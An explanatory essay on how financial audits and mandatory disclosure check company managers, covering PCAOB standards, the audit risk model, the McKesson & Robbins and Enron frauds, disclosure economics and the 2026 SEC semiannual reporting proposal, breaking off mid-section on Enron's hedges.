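# Financial audits and required disclosure as checks on more sophisticated firms

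## How outsiders check a company's accounts

A company's financial statements are its own periodic account of what it owns, owes, earned and spent. In an audit, an independent accountant examines those statements and publishes an opinion on them. Investors use the audited statements to price shares, banks use them to decide on loans, and regulators use them to judge whether the company has told the public the truth.

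Managers write the financial statements, but they know the business far better than any outsider and often gain if the accounts look good. Their bonuses may be linked to profit, they may hold share options, or a bank may be able to call in the company's loan if profit falls below an agreed level. Economists describe shareholders as the principal, who delegates a task, and managers as the agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. The same problem arises outside finance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors check AI developers' safety claims, arguing that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

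### Bookkeeping, and the guesses inside profit

Nearly all companies use double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants developed in the late Middle Ages. A clerk records every transaction in two places. If a company borrows 10 million, its cash rises by 10 million and so does its debt. If it sells goods on credit for 9 million that had cost it 6 million, the clerk adds 9 million to what customers owe and 9 million to revenue, then takes 6 million off stock and adds 6 million to costs. After every entry one equation must still hold:

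assets = liabilities + owners' equity

In the second example, assets have risen by 3 million, and so has equity, because the owners are 3 million better off. A clerk who enters only half a transaction, or mistypes one half, throws the books out of balance and finds out quickly. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't catch invented transactions, because an imaginary sale also has two halves (an imaginary customer's debt and imaginary revenue). A fraudulent company's books can therefore balance perfectly.

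Profit has a different weakness because it depends on guesses about the future rather than just a count of cash. Suppose a company earned 30 million this year before deducting the costs of a machine and of customers who won't pay. The machine was bought for 60 million, so this year's share of its cost is 6 million if it will last ten years and 10 million if it will last six. Customers owe the company 50 million, so the loss is 1 million if 2% of that is never paid and 3 million if 6% is never paid. Profit could therefore be anywhere between 17 and 23 million with the same machine, customers and cash in the bank, and an honest accountant might defend either figure.

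Accounting standards limit how a company can report its finances. American companies follow US GAAP ("generally accepted accounting principles"), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes. Most other countries use the International Financial Reporting Standards, or IFRS. Both specify what counts as an asset or a debt, when a sale becomes revenue (broadly, when the customer takes control of the goods) and what the company must explain in its notes. They differ in places. For example, GAAP lets a company calculate inventory costs as though it sold the newest items first, which IFRS forbids. IFRS also treats some spending on product development as an asset, while GAAP mostly makes it an immediate expense. Under either set of standards, management must still estimate how long a particular machine will last and which customers will default. The auditor judges whether those estimates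 are reasonable, which is much less clear-cut than checking whether some money exists.

### One claim through an audit

The claim "We hold 100 million in the bank" is about as clear-cut as any in financial statements, so it shows the audit procedure at its best. The rules below come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States.

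The auditor first breaks the claim into management's separate assertions. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five kinds, and the bank balance involves all of them. Management is asserting that the money was there on the date of the accounts (existence) and that the company has left out no account or overdraft (completeness). It is also asserting that the company has correctly converted any money held in euros (valuation) and that the money belongs to the company, not to a customer (rights). Finally, it is asserting that the statements show any hold a lender has on part of the money (presentation).

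The next step is the risk assessment under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, in which the auditor considers which of these could be badly wrong at this company. The risk in cash depends partly on who holds it, even though nobody has to estimate the amount. 100 million with a trustee abroad whom the auditor has never met is riskier than 100 million at the bank that runs the payroll. The auditor also wants to know who can open accounts, who can move money and whether anyone else compares the ledger with the bank's records. Such comparisons are internal controls, the company's own means of preventing and catching errors and fraud.

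The auditor then gathers evidence, and ranking that evidence by reliability is central to the method. The PCAOB trusts evidence more when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, and still more when the auditor obtains it directly. In effect, this ranks evidence by how little control the company has over it. A manager's answer to a question ranks last, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry of company staff as sufficient by itself. The company's cash ledger is somewhat better, if the controls over it work. A bank statement is better still, because the bank wrote it. But if the company forwards the statement as an electronic file, it could change a digit in seconds. A new paragraph of *AS 1105* therefore requires the auditor to find out how the company received and kept the file, and then either test whether the company altered it or test the controls over it. According to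 WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), the new paragraph takes effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Cash requires stronger evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor either to obtain an external confirmation, which is a reply directly from an outside party such as the bank, or to look directly at that party's own records, for instance by viewing the balance on the bank's secure website. The auditor picks the account, sends the request and receives the answer, and the company should not handle any of these steps. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. A blank form on which the bank fills in the balance gives stronger evidence than a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree, though fewer recipients complete the blank form.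 An unsigned reply, or one from an unexpected address, is a warning sign.

The PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register (2023) explains that when it proposed replacing its older confirmation standard, it had been bringing enforcement cases against auditors who broke the existing rules, including the one on keeping control of the confirmation process. Getting evidence directly from outside parties is easier than scrutinising the company's own documents, since the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries.

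Even an accurate bank confirmation gives the balance on only one day. If a company borrowed 100 million on 30 December and repaid it on 2 January, its bank could truthfully confirm a year-end balance that included the borrowed money. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider asking the bank about loans and guarantees as well. A confirmation is also unreliable if whoever sends it is dishonest, a weakness that the German payments company Wirecard later exploited.

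Suppose the bank replies that the balance is 99.4 million. The missing 0.6 million matters if it is material, meaning that the size or nature of the error would change a reasonable reader's decision. Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements* describes the traditional shortcut, under which auditors would let an error pass if it came to less than 5% of net income. For a company with a net income of 40 million, the threshold is 2 million, well above the missing 0.6 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, accepts the shortcut only as a first step. Its staff consider whether a reasonable person would very probably think the item important, and a percentage can't settle that. An error of 0.6 million may well be material if it turns a small loss into a small profit or hides a bribe.

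Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on the statements as a whole. In an unqualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". The auditor can also object to part of the statements, reject them altogether, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. An unqualified opinion provides reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Management remains responsible for the statements, and the auditor is responsible only for the opinion.

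### How much testing is enough

Auditors can't test everything, so they need some way of deciding when to stop. The usual tool is the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, and its three components. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests will miss it. Inherent and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

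Say the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 80% and thinks the controls would miss a misstatement half the time. Then

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

and the tests may miss at most one material misstatement in eight. If the controls turn out to be worthless, control risk goes to 100% and the allowance drops to 6.25%, or one in sixteen.

The appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures miss a misstatement and the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it too. Analytical procedures compare a figure with what related figures suggest it should be. For example, 100 million on deposit at 3% should earn about 3 million in interest, so if the company received none, the auditor should find out why. If analytical procedures would miss a misstatement half the time, the auditor can accept a one-in-four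 risk that the detailed tests miss it, because 0.50 × 0.25 again gives a detection risk of 0.125.

The PCAOB warns that the model is not meant as a complete formula, and the percentages going into it are judgements. The 5% is also a share of all audits, including those where the auditor finds a misstatement. In a hundred audits like the one above, a material misstatement gets past the company's controls in forty (0.80 × 0.50). The auditor finds thirty-five of these and misses five, which gives the 5%. The tests turn up nothing in sixty-five of the hundred audits, and five of those sixty-five sets of accounts are wrong, so the risk is 7.7% for a reader who knows only that the auditor found no problem.

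A more serious problem is that the arithmetic treats the risks as independent. That is roughly right for honest errors. A clerk who enters an invoice wrongly doesn't know which invoices the auditor will check and doesn't try to hide the mistake from the supervisor. But as the PCAOB's *AS 2401* on fraud acknowledges, managers who mean to deceive can override controls that seem to be working, falsify documents, and recruit employees or outsiders to back up the story. They also go through an audit every year and learn what the auditors look at.

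In the formula, inherent risk is 100% once management has decided to misstate the accounts, and control risk is also 100% if management can override the controls. Audit risk then equals detection risk. The 12.5% figure no longer applies, because the auditor calculated it for misstatements that no one was concealing. If management has prepared papers that would get past the planned tests six times in ten, the true audit risk is 60%, while the auditor's working papers still show 5%.

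The PCAOB's remedies are mostly meant to be hard to predict, such as counting cash without notice, visiting a warehouse the company doesn't expect, opening boxes, and checking stacks of goods for hollow centers. Because managers can override controls anywhere, the PCAOB also requires auditors to examine journal entries and other adjustments for signs of override. Habit hinders this work, and the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns of a bias in which auditors plan around the risk of error and overlook the risk of fraud.

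### McKesson & Robbins

The American case that forced auditors to look beyond their clients' paperwork broke in December 1938. McKesson & Robbins, a drug company on the New York Stock Exchange, had reported assets of more than $87 million for the end of 1937, and about $19 million of them did not exist. The fictitious assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million of customers' debts and $75,000 of cash. The SEC published its findings in 1940, and its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprints the summary.

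The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped under false names, one as assistant treasurer and one as head of the warehouse at Bridgeport, Connecticut. On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them. A firm named W.W. Smith supposedly sold them to foreign customers, and a Montreal bank, Manning & Company, supposedly handled the payments. The customers were real companies, but they had bought none of these drugs. The suppliers, W.W. Smith and the bank were fictitious or fronts, and the third brother ran their offices and mailing addresses.

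Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's businesses for fourteen years. Its staff checked the invoices, contracts and payment advices, which were consistent with one another because the conspirators had produced them all. They did not inspect the stock or write to the customers, and the profession regarded both steps as optional. They spent about 97% of their hours on the other parts of the company, chiefly its wholesale houses, which were genuine.

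By the time the SEC reported, accounting societies had already resolved that auditors should normally observe a client's inventory and confirm its customers' debts. The SEC endorsed the change and chose not to write detailed audit rules of its own. It also wanted directors who were not company officers to nominate the auditor and shareholders to elect it, because Coster or his comptroller had sent every letter appointing McKesson's auditor.

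Some accountants had concluded that only checking every transaction could have exposed the fraud. The SEC disagreed because the same staff would just have read more of the same fictitious documents. Visiting one Canadian warehouse would have been more useful than reading another ten thousand invoices. Today's standard, *AS 1105*, states more generally that collecting more poor evidence cannot make up for its poor quality.

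### What the public expects and what an audit promises

Time's *ACCOUNTING* reported that the average investor in 1939 was asking how imaginary stock could have deceived seasoned accountants. Price Waterhouse argued that this kind of examination could not be expected to detect a conspiracy led by the company's own president with help from inside and outside. It said that no system of controls could withstand such a conspiracy, and that these cases were too rare to justify the cost of the extra work. The SEC replied that a major purpose of an audit is to find gross overstatements, whether or not anyone colluded to produce them, and that auditors should also scrutinize the highest officers.

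Accountants now use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. In the McKesson case, the SEC had the stronger argument. The audit steps Price Waterhouse omitted were well known and already used by many accountants, and the SEC's report listed numerous oddities in the records that alert auditors could have followed up. But Price Waterhouse was right that no internal control can bind a chief executive who is willing to break it, and this limit is acknowledged in the present rules.

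Those rules fall between the two positions. The auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement "whether due to error or fraud", so looking for fraud is part of the job. But the PCAOB also states that absolute assurance is unattainable and that even a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud. An investor who takes an unqualified opinion to mean there is no fraud is therefore reading too much into it. Standard-setters keep moving the rules closer to the investor's position. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026) describes a revision of the international standard, ISA 240, that strengthens the auditor's responsibilities for fraud throughout the audit.

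### Checking a firm without being able to run it

Audits can work even though auditors know much less about a company than its managers do, and a result from cybernetics, the study of control systems, helps explain why. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956): a regulator needs as many distinct responses as the disturbances it must counter. If a hundred disturbances would each lead to a different outcome, a regulator with twenty responses can at best reduce the number of outcomes to five. Managers must counter an enormous range of disturbances, from a failed supplier to a rival's new product, and an auditor who tried to run the company would need a similar range of responses. But auditors only have to judge whether a limited number of claims are true, and they choose which ones to test. One reply from the bank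 guards against a forged statement, a made-up ledger entry and a thieving cashier, even if the auditor has imagined none of them. This advantage shrinks when managers can adapt their deception to the test. If they can also corrupt the source of the confirmation, the auditor needs a further response, and then perhaps another.

In a 1979 paper on "costly state verification", the economist Robert Townsend worked out what the cheapest arrangement for checking might look like. A borrower sees how a project turned out, but the lender has to pay a fee to find out. Verifying every time would be wasteful, so in Townsend's arrangement the lender accepts most reports unverified and pays for verification only when the report itself triggers it.

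Suppose a project yields 60, 100, 140 or 180 with equal probability, the borrower owes 90, and verification costs 8. If the borrower pays the 90, the lender doesn't need to know whether the project yielded 100, 140 or 180. If the borrower reports 60, the lender verifies and takes whatever is there. The borrower gains nothing by lying, because the only report that reduces the payment also triggers verification. The lender verifies one time in four, so verification costs 2 on average, instead of 8 if the lender verified every time. This contract is roughly an ordinary loan in which bankruptcy serves as the inspection.

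Random checks can be even cheaper, a possibility Townsend also raised. Suppose the lender verifies only some reports of 60 and takes everything from a borrower it catches lying. The borrower has the most to gain from lying when the yield is 100. Honesty then leaves the borrower 10, while an unchecked lie leaves 40. If the lender verifies three-quarters of the reports of 60, lying also leaves the borrower 10 on average (a quarter of 40), and the expected cost falls to 1.5.

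Company audits only partly follow this pattern. In the model, bad news triggers the check because the borrower wants to report too little. Managers of a listed company usually want to report too much, so good news needs checking instead. The law also requires an audit every year, whatever the accounts show. Within each audit, however, auditors follow a similar logic, doing light work on what looks ordinary and heavy work where the risk assessment or an odd result calls for it.

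The model relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that paying for verification reveals the truth. McKesson paid for an audit in each of those years, but the audits didn't reveal the truth because the auditors checked documents the conspirators had produced. The second is that a liar who gets caught loses enough to make honesty the better choice. In the example, the lender takes everything. For a company that publishes false accounts, the size of the loss depends on the law.

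## Laws that force companies to disclose

In the United States, required disclosure depends mainly on two Acts that Congress passed after the crash of 1929. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement before it sells new shares or bonds to the public. The statement must describe the company's business, managers, risks and plans for the money, and include audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and requires a company listed on an exchange to keep publishing reports for as long as its shares trade there. Neither Act lets the SEC block an investment merely for being a bad one, so a company may sell shares in a business with poor prospects if it discloses them.

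Under the 1933 Act, investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An investor who paid $20 for a share now worth $12 can claim $8, less any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. The company has almost no defence, but its directors, the banks that sold the issue and the auditor who approved the accounts can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives these gatekeepers, the outsiders whose approval a company needs, a financial reason to check what the company discloses.

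Investors have a harder time suing over an ordinary annual or quarterly report. They usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which dates from 1942, and must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can also sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful falsehoods. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify these reports personally.

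The 1934 Act left a large gap because many companies' shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended the Act's disclosure requirements to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold later fell to 500. These companies had to file regular reports and give shareholders information before votes, and their insiders had to report their own trades.

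### Would companies disclose anyway?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument suggesting that firms often don't need to be forced to disclose. Suppose three firms are worth 10, 20 and 30, and investors know the three values but not which firm is which. If every firm stays silent, investors will pay the average, 20, for each. The firm worth 30 can get more by proving its value, so it does. Investors then know that a silent firm is worth either 10 or 20, and they offer 15. This is less than the firm worth 20 could get by proving its value, so it discloses too. Only the firm worth 10 is left, and investors can work out its value from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

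The unravelling argument depends on disclosure being free. If proving its value costs a firm 6, the firm worth 30 still discloses, because it keeps 24 instead of the 20 it would get by staying silent. But the firm worth 20 would keep only 14 by disclosing and gets 15 by staying silent, so the unravelling stops. If investors already assumed that any silent firm was worth 10, however, the firm worth 20 would gain by paying the 6. In practice, the costs of disclosure include accountants' time and, often more importantly, the help the information gives competitors. A company that reveals a very profitable product line may attract a rival to it.

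The argument also works only if investors can verify firms' claims. If the firm worth 10 can announce that it is worth 30 without penalty, investors will ignore all announcements and go back to paying 20. Audits and penalties for fraud make the announcements credible, so even the case against compulsory disclosure depends on them.

Finally, investors have to know that a silent firm is withholding something. Suppose there are six firms, two worth 10, two worth 20 and two worth 30, and only one firm in each pair has evidence of its value that it could publish. The firms worth 20 and 30 that have evidence publish it. The silent group then contains the three firms without evidence and the firm worth 10 that is hiding its evidence. Investors can't tell these four apart, so they value each at the group's average of 17.5, and the firm hiding its evidence gains 7.5.

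People may also fail to infer bad news from silence. In laboratory games run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players who received no report tended to overestimate the hidden number, and senders with low numbers took advantage by staying silent. In real companies, managers decide what to disclose, and their interests can differ from the firm's. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, cites research suggesting that pay and career worries lead managers to hide bad news, particularly when they have little fear of lawsuits. It also notes that one company's figures help investors value its competitors, a benefit the company has no reason to consider even when it chooses well for itself.

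### What happened when the law changed

In 1964 George Stigler, a Chicago economist, made the first well-known attempt to measure the law's effect. He compared new industrial share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, and measured each against the market so that booms and crashes would not distort the result. In both periods the average new issue was about a fifth behind the market after one year. Stigler concluded that the SEC's registration rules had done little for buyers. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors, and that over longer periods the later issues had done better. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the two periods were about a quarter of a century apart, with the Depression and the Second World War between them.

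George Benston's 1973 study compared companies that the 1934 Act forced to publish their sales with companies that already did. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied published sales before the Act, so they served as a control group for the other 38%. If investors had badly needed those figures, the two groups' shares should have behaved differently once the law took effect. Benston found no meaningful difference in returns or risk. But this comparison tests only the value of adding a sales figure to accounts that usually showed profit already. Both groups also came under the Act's liability rules at the same time, so it would miss any benefit from making every company's numbers more trustworthy.

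The 1964 amendments provide a better test because they changed the rules for over-the-counter companies but not for listed companies, which had already been reporting for thirty years. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the two groups' returns between when the legislation was first proposed and when it took effect. After adjusting for company size, the ratio of book value to market value and recent price trends, they estimated that the most affected companies' shares gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to those of listed companies. They also found an abnormal gain of about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

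If companies had already been disclosing everything worth knowing, the new paperwork should have lowered their share prices slightly. The large estimate covers a long period in which other events could have moved the shares, but the gain around compliance is harder to attribute to such events. Greenstone and his co-authors could not tell how much of the money was new value and how much came at the expense of insiders, who could no longer exploit outside shareholders so easily.

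The result also applies to fairly large companies. In 1999 regulators began requiring every company on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small stocks, to file with the SEC. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that most of the companies that had not been filing left the service instead. Shares of those that stayed and complied became easier to trade, but many small firms evidently thought disclosure cost more than it was worth.

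### Does anyone read the filings?

Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the median American annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and that fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors accounted for almost all of the growth. Few people seem to read the reports promptly. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald removed automated traffic from the SEC's download records and counted an average of about 28 requests for a company's annual report on the day of filing and the day after.

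Disclosures can be hard to read as well as long. Feng Li (2008) scored annual reports with the Fog index, which adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of long words and multiplies the total by 0.4. A report with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 18, roughly the years of schooling a reader would need. Companies with lower profits had reports that were harder to read. Bad years may take more explaining, or managers may want readers to give up, as many did with Enron's footnotes.

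Twenty-eight readers could still be enough if they trade on what they find. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested this in "Lazy Prices", a study of American companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014. They measured how much each filing's wording differed from the previous year's. One of their measures divides the number of distinct words that appear in both documents by the number that appear in either. If each report uses 5,000 distinct words and 4,500 of them appear in both, the similarity is 4,500/5,500, or 82%.

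Most companies mainly copy last year's text in their filings, so a large change usually means that something has happened, usually something bad. Cohen and his co-authors found that buying the companies that had changed least and betting against those that had changed most earned abnormal returns of up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, before trading costs. Typical results were much smaller. Prices barely moved when the filings appeared, then adjusted over the following months as the bad news came out in other ways.

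More recent work on quarterly reports has found similar results. The SEC cites a December 2025 paper by Raluca Chiorean and colleagues, who found that companies that made larger changes to the text of their reports had lower returns both around the filing date and over the following quarter. An older study by Edward Li and K. Ramesh seems to conflict with this. They found that markets react to a quarterly report only when the company hasn't already issued an earnings release. Both findings are probably right, because investors trade on the profit figure within minutes, and an average reaction near zero can hide reactions to the minority of filings whose text contains something new.

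Language models could narrow this gap, since they can read 50,000 words for almost nothing. In a 2024 study, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev gave OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 company accounts with the names and dates removed. It correctly predicted whether earnings would rise or fall the next year about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for human analysts. The model was given only numbers, so the study doesn't show that it could interpret a difficult footnote.

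Zach (2026), in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker*, tested models on the public's letters to the SEC about semiannual reporting, which are much simpler than company filings. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on whether the writer supported the proposal in 132 of 137 letters, but their lists of the arguments in a letter matched exactly in only 34. Zach also told one version of each model to treat any letter as conditional unless its position was unmistakable. OpenAI's model applied that label 83 times and Anthropic's 36 times. An investor who asks a model whether a filing contains a warning may therefore get an answer that depends a good deal on the model and the wording of the question.

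Companies also adjust the wording of their filings to suit their readers, including computer programs. Sean Cao and colleagues found that after researchers published a standard dictionary of negative financial words in 2011, companies whose filings were often downloaded by programs began to use fewer of those words. Learning what a program looks for gives managers the same advantage as learning what an auditor looks for.

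### Quarterly reports or semiannual ones

American companies have had to file annual reports since 1935. The SEC required quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953, introduced semiannual reports in 1955, and has required quarterly reports since 1970. On 5 May 2026 it proposed making the quarterly reports optional. According to the SEC's *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, a company could tick a box on its annual report and then file one six-month report, Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The content and the 40- or 45-day deadline would stay the same, and an auditor would still review but not fully audit the figures. A company whose financial year is the calendar year now reports its January-to-March results by mid-May. If it switched to Form 10-S, investors might not see those results until mid-August, combined with the results for April to June.

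Supporters of semiannual reporting say it would save money and managers' time, and encourage more companies to list. One estimate, reported by the fund managers' association MFA (2026), puts the annual benefits at about $394 million and the costs at about $159 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to "let the market decide", and in Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026) he points out that semiannual reporting has caused no great trouble in Britain. But the hope of more listings looks optimistic, because the SEC's own proposal cites an estimate that regulatory costs explain only about 7% of the fall in companies' likelihood of going public after 2000.

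Another argument is that quarterly targets make managers short-sighted. The SEC cites a survey of 400 executives in which 78% said they would sacrifice at least a little long-term value to smooth earnings. Arthur Kraft and colleagues found that American companies invested less after they moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970. But when Britain imposed quarterly statements in 2007, researchers found no significant effect on investment. The British statements were much less detailed than a 10-Q, and many contained no sales or profit figures, so neither case closely matches the present one.

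Opponents worry mostly about the longer wait between reports. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between better- and worse-informed investors grows steadily after each earnings announcement and shrinks at the next one. During the wait, large funds can use satellite pictures of shops' car parks and other data that ordinary investors can't afford. CCMR (2026), a research group on capital markets, expects these gaps to be costly and the savings minimal. The evidence from 1970 is mixed. One study found that compulsory quarterly reports did not make share prices reflect earnings sooner, while another found that more frequent reporting, even when compulsory, narrowed information gaps and lowered companies' cost of capital.

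The SEC's main answer is that companies will keep reporting quarterly if investors want it, because those that stop will find capital more expensive. This is the unravelling argument again, and the SEC concedes several weaknesses in it, including that some managers would rather hide bad news and that a company which chooses quarterly reports can't credibly promise to continue. Austria offers some evidence of what companies do when they can choose. After the Vienna exchange's top segment dropped its quarterly requirement, few companies stopped quarterly reporting altogether, but most left out the notes. If American companies did the same, investors would still get the headline profit but lose the detail, which the research on changing text suggests they already neglect.

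Professional investors mostly oppose the plan. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, describes a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers in which 62% opposed replacing quarterly filings with semiannual ones, and only 32% expected companies to keep filing quarterly by choice. Of the 11,997 individual letters that Zach's tracker had classified by 9 July, about 97% opposed the proposal. Letter writers are not a random sample, but only 43% of respondents opposed a change when the SEC asked about reporting frequency in 2018.

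There are two less drastic options. The Investment Adviser Association would keep the quarterly schedule but shorten the form. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of scholars who comment on the agency's work, also wants quarterly reports to stay compulsory, but it prefers an optional system to a compulsory semiannual one. The commissioners would have to vote again to adopt a final rule (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which a group of Wharton professors argue that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

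## Enron: complex deals that few outsiders could follow

Enron, a Houston company, started out in gas pipelines and became America's best-known energy trader. It filed the annual and quarterly reports that the law required, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave its annual accounts unqualified opinions. Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Kroger, a former prosecutor in the case, notes in *Enron, Fraud, and Securities Reform* that *Fortune* magazine had named Enron the country's most innovative company five years running, and that its investors lost about $61 billion in 2001.

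Much of what is known about Enron's deals comes from two investigations. In *Report of Investigation*, three Enron directors, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), examined the company's business with partnerships that its own employees ran. They could not force anyone to talk, and Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, refused to answer most of their questions. The bankruptcy court then appointed an examiner, Neal Batson, who produced four reports. In the last, *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, Batson (2003) concluded that Enron had combined special purpose entities with six accounting techniques to manipulate its accounts, in violation of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

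### Reporting ten years of profit at once

Under mark-to-market accounting, a company revalues an asset every quarter at its current market price and reports the change as profit or loss. This works well for shares that trade every day. In 1992 the SEC let Enron apply the method to long-term gas contracts, most of which had no market price.

Suppose Enron agrees to supply a customer with gas for ten years. The customer will pay 10 million a year, and Enron expects the gas to cost 8 million a year. Under ordinary accounting, Enron reports a profit of 2 million each year if its forecast is right. Under mark-to-market accounting, it works out what the ten annual profits are worth today and reports the total when it signs. With a discount rate of 8%, the total is

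2/1.08 + 2/1.08² + … + 2/1.08¹⁰ = 13.4 million

If Enron's traders assume that the gas will cost only 7 million a year, the profit at signing rises to 20.1 million. Enron has received no cash in either case. An auditor can compare next year's forecast with prices on an exchange. But hardly anyone trades gas for delivery ten years from now, so the later figures come from the company's own model.

The method also makes profit growth harder to sustain. In its second year, the contract adds only about 1.1 million of profit, because the remaining payments are closer and therefore worth more. To report another 13.4 million, Enron has to sign nearly as much new business as it did the year before, and it has to sign more than that if profit is to grow.

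A Brazilian deal shows how much accounting goals could shape a transaction. Enron owned 65% of a company that was building a power plant at Cuiabá, and an Enron subsidiary had a contract to supply the gas. In September 1999 Enron sold a 13% stake in the plant for $11.3 million to LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed. Enron then claimed that it no longer controlled the plant, which allowed it to mark part of the gas contract to market. It reported $65 million of income from the contract in the second half of 1999. Although the project later ran into serious technical and environmental problems, Enron bought the stake back in 2001 for $14.4 million, giving LJM1 the highest return the agreement allowed. One employee told Powers and his colleagues that, according to Fastow, there was a clear understanding that Enron would buy back the stake if nobody else wanted it. If there was such an understanding,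 Enron had never really sold the stake and should not have reported the $65 million.

### Chewco and the 3% rule

Profits of this kind didn't provide cash to pay bills, and Enron was also spending heavily on new businesses that would bring in little cash for years. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating, which its trading business depended on, and issuing shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore looked for ways to borrow without showing the debt.

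A special purpose entity is a separate legal entity that a company sets up for a narrow task, and most are not used for fraud. Schwarcz (2005), in *Enron and the Use and Abuse of Special Purpose Entities*, describes the usual arrangement. A company whose customers owe it 100 million sells those debts to the entity, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. The company gets cash early, and the investors bear the loss if the customers don't pay.

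In the 1990s an American company could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and independent investors supplied at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets could thus owe $97 million without any of the debt appearing in the company's accounts, as long as outsiders stood to lose the other $3 million. Enron aimed for exactly 3%, although the SEC's staff regarded that as a minimum that might be too low for some entities.

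In 1997 Enron needed a new partner for JEDI, an investment partnership it controlled jointly with California's public pension fund. The fund was leaving, and without another independent partner Enron would have to put JEDI's debts on its own balance sheet. Enron found no suitable partner, so it helped one of Fastow's subordinates, Michael Kopper, create Chewco, which bought the fund's share for $383 million.

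Almost all of the money was debt. Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI advanced another $132 million. That left $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, to come from outside investors. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies. The paperwork used the word "yield" for interest, so that Barclays could describe the money as a loan while Enron described it as an investment. Such double descriptions were fairly common at the time. But Barclays also wanted security, so JEDI provided $6.6 million in cash for reserve accounts that Barclays could claim. Because this cash protected part of the bank's money, at most $4.9 million was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

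Chewco had therefore failed the test from the start, which meant that JEDI failed too. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its profits for the four years by $405 million. Powers and his colleagues could not explain the mistake, because Enron had every reason to find the missing $6.6 million from a real investor. Enron paid Kopper and his co-investor more than $10 million when it bought Chewco out.

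### Insurance from an entity that owned Enron shares

Enron also marked to market its stakes in young technology and energy companies. When their prices rose in 1999 and 2000, Enron reported large profits. It then wanted protection against a fall, but many of the stakes were so large or so hard to sell that no outside firm would insure them at a reasonable price.

In an ordinary hedge, a company pays someone else to take on a risk. Suppose Enron owns shares worth $100 million in a start-up, and a bank agrees to cover any loss. If their value falls to $20 million, the bank pays Enron $80 million of its own money.

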